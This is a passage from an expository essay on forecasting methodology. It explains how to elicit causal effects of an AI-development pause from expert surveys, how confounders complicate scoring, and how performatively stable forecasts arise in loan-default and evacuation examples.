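A survey can also ask directly for the causal effect. Some published estimates about AI policy are of this kind. For example, a person familiar with Moonshot estimated how much losing rented chips abroad would delay its releases. The estimate was of the effect of the loss itself, rather than what someone could infer about the company from it.

The wording has to make clear whether experts should answer as observers of a pause or as if they were imposing it. "What is the probability of the milestone if there is a pause?" can mean either. If half of the expert panel in the pause example answers each way, the average answers are 52 percent with a pause and 47 percent without one. The 5-point difference is neither the effect of the pause nor the difference in conditional forecasts. Attributing the pause to a cause unrelated to AI progress, such as a court ruling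 on a procedural point, would help. A panel would also need to know what happens without a pause. The AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast, for example, assumes a laboratory that runs at full speed without regulation.

Direct answers are hard to score because only one of the two outcomes happens. A second expert might believe that a pause has no effect. This expert puts the chance of fast progress at 46 percent, and the chance of a pause at 35 percent if progress is fast and 12 percent if it is slow. The expert also puts the chance of the milestone at 80 percent with fast progress and 20 percent with slow, whether or not there is a pause. These beliefs imply the same conditional forecasts as before, 63 and 43 percent, and the same 22.5 percent chance of a pause. The two experts would therefore get identical scores on every question about these forecasts, even though they disagree about whether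 a pause lowers the risk by 10 percentage points or not at all.

More detailed questions can separate them. If the survey defines "fast progress" by something measurable, such as the doubling time of METR's horizon in the year before the decision, experts can give the milestone's probability under fast and slow progress, each with and without a pause. For fast progress with a pause, the first expert says 70 percent and the second says 80. Averaging the differences between the pause and no-pause probabilities, weighted by the chances of fast and slow progress, gives an effect of −10 percentage points for the first expert and zero for the second. Each of the four probabilities is a conditional forecast that can be scored if its condition occurs.

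Even then, one outcome would hardly show whether 70 or 80 percent was right, and the calculation assumes that speed is the only confounder. The calculation also fails if the survey measures speed after the pause has begun, because the pause will have changed that speed. Dynomight mentions markets with such control variables but dislikes them for reasons like these. A regulator could instead ask experts to predict the results of randomised experiments, and give more weight to those who do well. The regulator would still have to judge whether skill at predicting the results of small experiments carries over to predicting the effect of a global pause.

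### Forecasts that change the outcome

Besides influencing the choice of a policy, a published forecast can change the outcome through other people's reactions. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general mathematical form in 2020 and called it *performative prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

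As an invented example, suppose that a predicted default probability of p leads to an interest rate that makes the actual probability 0.08 + 0.6p. A bank with records from a time when it charged everyone the lowest rate will predict 8 percent. It then observes 12.8 percent, updates its prediction, observes 15.7 percent, and so on. The predictions converge to 20 percent, where prediction and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*, and they prove that repeated updating reaches one if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

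At the stable point the forecast is correct but a poor guide to action, because it implies that these customers are risky when 12 of the 20 percentage points of default risk come from the interest rate. Scoring the forecaster by mean squared error doesn't fix this. The error is 0.16 at the stable point but only 0.08 if the forecaster predicts zero, because that prediction leads to low interest rates, which make default rarer and therefore easier to predict. A forecaster who understood this and cared only about the score would publish a number that was too low.

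Sometimes no published forecast can be right. Suppose a flood has a 60 percent chance of killing people in a town, an evacuation would cut this to 20 percent, and the government will evacuate if the published forecast is above 50 percent. Any forecast above 50 percent is too high, because the government evacuates and the risk falls to 20 percent. Any other forecast is too low, because the government doesn't evacuate and the risk stays at 60 percent. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both numbers, 60 percent without an evacuation and 20 percent with one, as long as the numbers are estimates of what the evacuation would do.
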